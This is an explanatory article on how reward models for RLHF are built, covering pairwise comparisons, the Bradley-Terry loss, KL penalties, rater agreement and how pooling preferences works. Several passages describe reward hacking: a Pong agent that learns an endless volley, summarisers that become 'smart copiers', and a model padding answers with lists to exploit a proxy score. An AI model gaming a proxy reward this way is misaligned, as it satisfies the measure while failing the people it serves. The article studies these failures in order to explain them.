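# Reward Models: How Predicted Human Preferences Are Used to Train AI Systems

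## Why a model predicts what raters would say

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how much human raters would like the response. Developers use it to train another model, which people will talk to. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and became widely known in 2022 through OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Raters provide recorded choices between responses, and the reward model's number is then used in place of their judgments during training.

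Developers train a model to predict raters' judgments because many of the things people want from an answer have no formula. A program can check that 17 × 23 is 391, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether a condolence letter is tactful. Most people can still read two such letters and say which is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is not clear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour even if they can't demonstrate it.

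Asking people which of two answers is better has practical advantages over asking for a mark out of ten or a written answer. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than absolute scores, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same difficulty with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that qualities such as politeness or creativity are hard to pin down in a single correct response, and that comparing two candidates often takes a person much less effort than writing the ideal one.

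### Language models and reinforcement learning

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probability. The resulting model writes fluently and can supply a good deal of information. But as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

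All training needs a signal, a number computed from the model's output that shows which way to adjust the parameters. In pretraining, the signal is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes next, applies the same signal to a smaller collection of good responses, often written by people. This helps a lot, but the signal is crude. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that it doesn't distinguish making up a fact from choosing a different synonym, since both depart from the example. The signal also pushes the model to imitate any poor examples in the collection.

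Reinforcement learning does not use an example output. The model produces its own output, something outside the model returns a reward (a number for how good the output was), and the training procedure shifts the parameters to make outputs with high rewards more probable. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the game position and the response to the move, but there is no score. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes the reward model as supplying the rewards that the environment supplies in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers have to train it on people's preferences.

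The main model is the one being trained, which papers usually call the policy. The reference model is the main model as it was before this stage of training, normally just after supervised fine-tuning.

### What it would cost to ask people

People could in principle assign every reward themselves, but it would take a lot of time. If training needs a million scored responses and a rater spends one minute on each, the scoring takes about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

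A million scored responses is a realistic figure. Each of the training runs of Ziegler and colleagues used two million, which would take some 33,000 hours at a minute each. Hiring more raters only partly solves the problem, because the main model changes as it trains and needs new scores as it changes. Those runs took responses in batches of 512 or 1,024, so raters would have had to finish about 2,000 to 4,000 batches per run while the computers waited. Their raters actually supplied 5,000 judgements for the easiest tasks and 60,000 for summarisation. Even a minute per judgement may be optimistic, since Stiennon and colleagues reported that collecting 64,832 comparisons of summaries took thousands of hours, which is at least nearly two minutes each.

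A reward model saves raters work only if it generalises, giving sensible scores to responses that no rater has seen. It helps that developers build it from a language model already trained on text. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles, where the larger version agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which raters agreed with each other. This suggests that a reward model can generalise to new subject matter, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the responses themselves change because a model is training to score well on them.

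### Once round the loop

In one of the Reddit posts in that study, a young man asks for tips for a first date, a bicycle ride to the beach. The main model writes several summaries of the post. A rater reads the post and two of the summaries and picks the better one, perhaps because only that one mentions that this is his first date ever. The prompt (the post), the two responses (the summaries) and the rater's choice make up one comparison.

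Once raters have made tens of thousands of comparisons, developers train the reward model. They take a copy of a language model and replace its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, with a layer that outputs a single score, r. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the response the rater chose in each comparison tends to get the higher r. This method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one response being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

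Training can now continue for a while without the raters. The main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores every answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most early work used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training also subtracts a penalty from the score if the main model strays too far from the reference model.

Raters then return to compare new responses, because the main model no longer writes the kind of response the reward model learned from. How much this step matters depends on the task. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. In that test, a program replaced the raters and picked the better clip by the game's true score.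 Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh comparisons made no clear difference when the task was to continue a story in a certain style, but for summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the model trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time. In practice, developers have often followed this step only loosely. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

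### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. On the robotics tasks, 700 human labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 labels, and the results were mixed. The system played some games well but never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the most persuasive demonstration, 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The researchers estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and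 about $25 in computing.

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Raters made 5,000 judgements, each time choosing the best of four continuations. After training on these judgements, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The models trained to summarise articles became what the paper calls "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the article and skipping the preamble. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and some seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

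Stiennon and colleagues treated this as a data problem and put most of their effort into fixing it. They trained their raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement, until raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time). They then used the resulting reward model to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and raters preferred its summaries to those written by the original posters in 61% of judgements. For a model ten times larger with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from longer summaries. After a correction for length, the preference for the human-feedback models fell by about five points, though raters still preferred the largest one's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

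InstructGPT applied the recipe to the wide range of requests that customers made of a general-purpose model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. They used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of another 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so a contractor could produce many comparisons after reading a prompt once. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Raters preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers,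 and not to human values in general.

In 2025 and 2026, developers use reward models alongside automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running a program against tests. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes rule-based rewards and, for open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preferences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the checks for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces the conventional single-number reward model with a model that judges responses using rubrics, or lists of criteria.

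### KL divergence and Goodhart's law

The charge for straying needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), written K here. For each possible output, take the logarithm of the main model's probability divided by the reference model's, and average these logarithms using the main model's own probabilities:

K = Σ p_main × ln(p_main / p_ref)

K is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the reference model opens its answer with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, and training moves the main model to 90% "Yes" and 10% "No". Then K = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. If training had changed nothing, K would be zero. K also depends on the direction of the change, so a move from 90/10 to 50/50 gives about 0.51 nats. The divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, and twenty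 independent shifts like the first one would total about 7.4 nats.

The KL penalty is K multiplied by a weight, β, that the developers choose. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded story continuations only for positive sentiment, so the reward didn't require the text to make sense. They wrote that without the penalty, training would have led to incoherent continuations. The penalty also keeps the main model's responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be reliable.

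That caution is necessary because r is a proxy reward, a score that training raises as a stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For example, a reward model might slightly overrate answers that end in a neat list. Among ordinary answers the flaw barely matters, because quality accounts for most of the differences in score. But adding a list is much easier than getting the answer right, so training to raise the score can teach a model to add lists instead of improving its answers.

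A proxy reward can differ from what people want because the reward model mispredicts the judgements it was trained on, or because those judgements don't reflect what people want. The Pong player exploited the first kind of gap. The judgements in that case followed the game's true score, so rater error didn't cause the gap, and fresh comparisons during training can narrow such gaps. The smart copiers may have exploited the second kind, between what raters chose and what makes a good summary. More comparisons from the same raters under the same instructions would only have taught the reward model the same shortcut more accurately.

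Hand-written measures also have this problem, and it is often worse. ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that it matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from their supervised models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on the better summaries from their human-feedback models. When they selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model. Even so, under strong enough optimisation, an early version of the reward model ended up giving higher scores to the summaries that raters liked less.

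## How comparisons become scores

What a reward model can learn depends on the choices developers give raters. Developers have used different methods to select the prompts, the responses and the format of raters' answers.

### Collecting the comparisons

Prompts should resemble the requests the finished system will get. In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), raters wrote their own prompts and chose between two responses to each. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, sampling them to cover a range of topics, difficulty levels and languages. The dataset's 40,476 samples include science questions, code and text in 13 languages besides English.

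The two responses have to differ enough for the choice between them to be informative. Meta took its responses from two variants of its own model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and never paired a model with itself. But the reward model also has to learn from responses like the main model's own. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook on RLHF, recommends taking responses from the model in training or its close relatives. For this reason, Meta collected new comparisons every week from its latest models, and ended up with about 1.4 million.

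For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair independently. They could look things up online but couldn't use language models, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Science prompts went to people with a relevant degree and coding prompts to people who had worked as software engineers. More than 6,400 people took part. This work is expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

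Most raters also record how strongly they prefer the response they chose. The HelpSteer3 scale runs from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used the same scale for an earlier dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They left out zero so that raters would have to choose a side and look closely at small differences. Ties still appeared when the team combined the ratings. For each pair, they kept the three ratings closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and rounded the average to a whole number. Two ratings of −1 and one of 1, for example, gave a score of 0. In total, 22% of the samples scored 0, and the team left them out of training.

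Meta was stricter with Llama 3, training only on pairs that raters had placed in the top two of four levels of preference strength (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). This may be because weaker preferences are harder to predict. Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", where guessing would score 50%.

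Strength labels are also hard to compare between groups of raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one vendor mostly called one response plainly better, while ratings from another vendor, which handled the languages other than English, clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, or that the second group had easier prompts. Many developers avoid the problem by keeping only the record of which response the rater preferred.

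Raters can also order more than two responses, as they did for InstructGPT. For Llama 3, some raters improved the response they had chosen, which gave a ranking, from best to worst, of the edited, chosen and rejected responses. In all these formats, "better" means only better than the alternatives shown. If both responses to a medical question are wrong, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns from that choice.

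### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters choose between responses, but training requires a separate score for each response. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts such choices into scores. People have also used it to rank sports teams from their match results.

Suppose every response has a strength s, which is a positive number, and that its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the total strength:

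P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A response with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so it is convenient to write the strength as s = e^r, where r can be anything. This gives

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

and dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

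The sigmoid function turns any number, here the gap between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training looks for the parameters that would have made the recorded choices most probable. The probability of all M choices together is the product of M separate probabilities, and since products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, developers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They then change the sign, so that lower is better. For each comparison, this leaves the loss

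−log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and training lowers the average of this loss over the M comparisons. Direct preference optimisation, a related method, applies the same kind of loss to the main model itself and does without a separate reward model.

A ranking of several responses can enter this formula as a set of pairs. Lambert describes an alternative, the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top response has a 67% chance of coming first, and the next has a 73% chance of beating the last, so the whole order has a probability of about 49%. With two responses, Plackett-Luce is the same as Bradley-Terry.

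### One comparison, worked through

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 0.73. If the rater prefers A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater prefers B, which had a predicted probability of 0.27, the loss is 1.31. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every comparison.

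Training then raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. That amount is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, so unexpected choices move the scores more. If the rater chose A, this difference is 0.27. With a step size of 0.1, A rises to 1.227, B falls to 0.173, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A goes from 73% to 74%. If the rater chose B, the difference is 0.73, so A falls to 1.127, B rises to 0.273, and the predicted probability drops to 70%.

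Suppose 100 raters compare the same two summaries and 73 of them prefer A. The 73 small pushes to widen the gap roughly cancel the 27 large pushes to narrow it, so the gap stays at 1. In general, the gap settles where the predicted probability that a rater chooses A matches the share of raters who do. If every rater chooses A, the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues, because no finite gap gives a predicted probability of 100%.

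The gap between two responses' scores measures how reliably raters pick one over the other, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone will prefer a letter without a spelling mistake to the same letter with one, so the gap can become large even though the difference is trivial. Two serious but opposed pieces of advice may split raters evenly and receive equal scores.

Cleaning the data changes the scores. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured agreement between raters with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgements and 0.878 after they removed outliers, disputed pairs and ties. Cleaning removes noise but also makes the raters look more unanimous than they were, so a reward model fitted to the cleaned data will tend to predict their choices too confidently.

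The worked example treats the two scores as separate numbers. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same network of billions of parameters, so an adjustment made for one summary changes the scores of many others. This is how a reward model can score responses that no rater has seen.

### Why only differences count

If both summaries gain five points, to 6.2 and 5.2, the gap is still 1 and the prediction stays the same. Scores that are all shifted by the same amount fit the comparisons equally well, so the level of the scores is arbitrary. Developers usually set the level after training by subtracting a constant. For InstructGPT, they chose the constant so that the demonstrations written by contractors scored zero on average. A score of 1.5 then means that a rater should prefer the response to one that scored zero about 82% of the time.

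Scores are less reliable for comparing responses to different prompts. Raters nearly always compare responses to the same prompt, so one could add five points to every response to a request for a poem, and nothing to the responses to a tax question, without changing any prediction that the training data can test. A poem that scores 3 therefore isn't necessarily a better response to its prompt than a tax answer that scores 1. The network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so the score levels won't be wildly different, but the comparisons don't put them on a common scale.

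This doesn't matter when choosing between several responses to one prompt, but it can matter when developers apply a single cut-off across different prompts. When Meta selected training data for Llama 3, it treated examples in the top quarter of reward-model scores as high quality, which may have favoured some kinds of prompt over others. Meta also asked a Llama model to rate the same examples and found that its selections often differed from the reward model's, although there are other possible reasons for that.

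Comparing responses to different prompts would put their scores on a common scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the mathematics allows such comparisons. To test them, they used an existing reward model in place of the raters and treated its scores as the truth (a gold reward). Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better responses than those trained on the usual comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

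Comparing responses across prompts had the greatest advantage over comparing them within a prompt when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. In one test, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and compared only the two that ranked in the middle. Comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, while comparisons across prompts still worked. When they compared the best of the ten with the worst, the advantage largely disappeared. Randomly picked pairs were much closer to the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem is probably common in practice.

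It is less clear that this would work with people. A gold reward model can score any two texts and subtract one score from the other. A person asked whether a decent poem is better than a decent explanation of capital gains tax may have no stable answer, and might pick the response to the more interesting prompt.

### A language model with one output

Nearly all reward models of this kind are language models with a different last layer. For each token in a text, a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that reflects that token and everything before it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the list typically has 4,096 entries. The reward model's last layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to get the score, r.

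The reward model takes the prompt followed by the response as input and computes a score from the hidden state at the last token. A language model processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole response. During training, the model scores both responses in a comparison, but afterwards it can score a single response.

A response's score is w·φ, where φ is the hidden state at the last token and w is the weights. The difference in score between responses A and B is w·(φ(A) − φ(B)). Liu and colleagues note that fitting the weights is therefore logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two responses' hidden states. In practice, training also adjusts the rest of the network, so the hidden states come to reflect what raters care about.

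The same formula shows which comparisons are worth collecting. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison grows with the difference between the two responses' hidden states and with P × (1 − P), where P is the chance that A wins. This product is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and about 0.05 when one has a 95% chance. The best pairs therefore have very different texts but a winner that is hard to predict. Two nearly identical responses provide very little information, even if the rater compares them carefully.

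Starting from a pretrained model matters because developers have so few comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its roughly 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared in more than 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. Working out a separate score for each of N responses would take at least on the order of N × log N random comparisons, and developers have about N/2. Reward modelling works with so few only because the pretrained network already represents similar texts in similar ways, so a choice between two summaries also provides information about thousands of others. The reward model can also inherit values from its pretraining.

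Developers differ over which model to start from. For Llama 2, Meta used versions of the chat model itself so that the reward model would have the same knowledge. The company worried that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour made-up facts. For Llama 3, Meta started from the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues got better results from a version of Llama 3.1 that could already follow instructions than from the pretrained version.

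Larger reward models tend to be more accurate. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Meta also found that larger models did better with the same data, and that accuracy was still rising when it had used all its comparisons. But a reward model has to score every response the main model produces in training, so a larger one requires more computing. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT, even when the main model had 175 billion, partly to save computing and partly because training a reward model of that size was unstable.

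Most developers make only one pass through the comparisons. A network this large can memorise individual choices, and Meta found that further passes led to overfitting, where a model does better on its training data but worse on new data. Rankings can cause overfitting even within a single pass. When a rater ranks nine responses, each one appears in eight of the 36 pairs. The InstructGPT developers first shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted because it was repeatedly trained on the same responses. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single step, which also took less computation because the network had to read each response only once.

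### What the model assumes

Sun and colleagues list the conditions that must hold for the Bradley-Terry formula to describe raters exactly. Each response to a prompt must have one true value that is the same for everyone. Each rater must see that value with some personal error added and pick the response that looks better to them. The difference between a rater's errors on the two responses must follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, and be independent across comparisons.

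The exact shape of the curve is probably the least important concern. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927 using the normal distribution instead of the logistic, and after rescaling, the two models give very similar predictions for all but the most lopsided pairs.

The assumption that each response has a single value is more restrictive. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. The gaps also have to add up. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Groups of people can easily break these rules, even when each person is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best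 fit gives all three responses the same score, as it would if the raters had been guessing.

Independence fails in more ordinary ways. If a rater misreads the prompt, that mistake affects all 36 pairs from their ranking, so the pairs provide less information than 36 separate judgements. Errors that most raters share are worse, because collecting more comparisons doesn't average them out. In HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, or that people favour what they read last. Shuffling the order can correct for a preference for the last response read. But it won't help if most raters are too impressed by confident writing, and the formula will then include confidence in its estimate of a response's true value.

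### Whether it has to be Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues argue that the method can work despite these doubtful assumptions because the probabilities don't need to be right. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one needs the scores only to put the responses in the correct order. Scores of 1, 2 and 5 lead to the same pick as scores of 10, 11 and 12. The researchers call this requirement order consistency. On their account, the Bradley-Terry model is sufficient to achieve it but not necessary.

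A simpler alternative is to split each comparison into two examples, label the preferred response "won" and the rejected one "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single response. The score is the classifier's output before it is converted into a probability. A good response will sometimes be labeled "lost" because it was compared with a better one, but over many comparisons, better responses win more often.

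The researchers compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of prompts. A gold reward model again supplied the labels, with between 5% and 38% of them wrong. Each reward model then chose the best of 500 responses, and the researchers checked its choice against the gold score. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reports that classifiers also generally did better on two more datasets.

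This result is striking because Bradley-Terry lost even though the researchers generated the wrong labels with the same sigmoid rule it assumes. However, the experiments involved no human raters and used small models that worked from fixed summaries of the text, whereas developers normally retrain an entire language model.

The order of the scores is enough to pick the best of several responses, but reinforcement learning works with average scores, which depend on the spacing between them. Suppose one way of answering always scores 2, while another scores 5 half the time and 0 the other half. The second has the higher average, 2.5. If the 2 becomes a 4 and the other scores stay the same, the order of the three scores doesn't change, but the first way of answering now has the higher average, and training would favour it. Spacing also affects how much the KL penalty matters, because training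 weighs gains in score against distance from the reference model.

### Ratings and strength of preference

Raters can instead mark each response on a fixed scale, without comparing it to another. The reward model then learns by regression, with training reducing the squared difference between its output and the rater's mark. The HelpSteer2 raters marked responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a reward model with five outputs can predict all five marks. The separate marks give developers some idea of why a response scored well. A fixed scale also allows scores to be compared across different tasks. If raters use the scale the same way for poems and tax answers, a 3 for one should mean it is as good as a 3 for the other.

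Fixed scales are coarse, though. In 45.5% of the pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness mark, the raters still consistently preferred one of them.

The HelpSteer2 raters both scored and compared the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could test the two methods on equal terms. They also tried two ways of using the strength of each preference, m, which was 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. One, taken from Llama 2, subtracts m as a margin in the loss, −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m), so a stronger preference requires a larger gap between the two scores to reach the same loss. The other multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which has the same effect as repeating the stronger preferences in the data. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

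| Training method | RewardBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley-Terry multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

These differences are small, and the benchmark may not reliably separate models this good. Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench in their HelpSteer3 paper because the best scores had passed 95% and formatting revealed the correct answer in some pairs. Data quality seems to matter far more than the choice of loss. On the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, reward models built on Llama 3 70B scored at most 60% after training on any of three older datasets, and above 80% after training on HelpSteer2.

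The evidence on margins is mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that adding a margin to every comparison improved the reward model. Meta saw a benefit with Llama 2, mostly on pairs where the responses were clearly different, but the benefit shrank as Meta collected more data, and the company dropped the margin for Llama 3.

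## Whose judgement the scores represent

A reward model gives each response a single score even when raters disagree, and it isn't obvious whose opinion that score expresses.

### How often raters agree

Papers on reward models often put agreement between raters at 60% to 75%. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) gives this range and cites three earlier studies, but they measured different things. The 60% matches a figure from Ziegler and colleagues for how often they agreed with one another when picking the best of four texts. Guessing would give 25% on that task, so 60% shows much stronger agreement than it would with two texts. Their hired raters matched the researchers' choices only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated average agreement at 73% for choices between two summaries. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports that one person's choice matched the majority of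 three others 66% of the time.

Quan is wrong to infer from 75% agreement that at least 25% of the labels are noise. If every pair has a right answer and two raters make independent mistakes, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so 75% agreement means that each is wrong about 15% of the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) simulated human disagreement by flipping 25% of the labels, but two raters with that error rate would agree on only 62.5% of pairs.

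Other agreement rates vary a lot with the task. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement was close to 80% on 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), where raters could also declare a tie. But three people judging emotional conversations for *AttuneBench* (2026) agreed on 57.6% of pairs on average, and people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed 56% of the time. The last two figures are not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

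Clearer instructions can help raters agree. Quan split 200 pairs of creative texts into two groups. For one group, raters just chose the better text in each pair. For the other, they first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, and their overall choices agreed more often. Discussion also increases agreement. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some disagreement evidently comes from oversight, although people who discuss a choice may also give way to one another.

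Much of the remaining disagreement is probably a matter of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been public only in combined form. Raters chose different responses, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. About a fifth of the disagreements involved an unclear prompt. Factual mistakes and other errors played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. These causes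 are the researchers' own judgements, on which they agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6).

### What pooling does

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer response A and 40% strongly prefer response B. If the data record only their choices, training scores A about 0.41 higher than B, because a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) predicts a 60% win rate for A. The gap would be the same if the majority felt strongly and the minority hardly cared, or if nobody had a firm view and every rater picked A six times out of ten.

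The response most people prefer can still be worse on average if the minority's preference is stronger. If A is worth one point more than B to each person in the majority, and B is worth five points more than A to each person in the minority, B is better by 1.4 points per person on average. This assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's, which is disputable. But a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring response gives everyone A without considering whether the strength of people's preferences should affect the choice.

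Recording the strength of each preference can preserve some of this information. Suppose three of five raters mark A slightly better and two mark B much better. If training multiplies the loss by 1 for a slight preference and 3 for a strong one, the gap between the scores becomes ln(0.6/1.2), or about 0.69 in favour of B. However, data cleaning can remove the minority's ratings before training starts. The HelpSteer2-Preference rule of keeping the three closest ratings would leave only the three identical ratings for A.

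A personalised reward model avoids pooling by taking information about the person as an input, along with the prompt and response. It could then score A higher for some users and B higher for others. This requires enough comparisons from each kind of person and a way to tell which kind a new user is. Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier work on such models relied on simulated disagreements, in which researchers decided what people disagreed about and how often. Personalisation also can't settle questions that need one answer for everyone, such as which dangerous requests a system should refuse.

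### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or a passing mistake. They proved that, under hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of responses is compared equally often and the model can give each response any score.

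Borda count always follows the majority when there are two responses, but it may not when there are three. Suppose 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, averaging 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, averaging 70%. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these results gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's, although most raters prefer A to B. If C were left out, A would score higher. The scores therefore depend partly on which other responses developers choose to include.

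Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of Borda count. If the majority in this example claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Borda count partly accounts for how strongly people prefer a response, because ranking it last lowers its score more than ranking it second. But it can still miss a large benefit to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, trained on feedback from mostly well-off users. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little time, but poorer students may not get the information they need to afford college.

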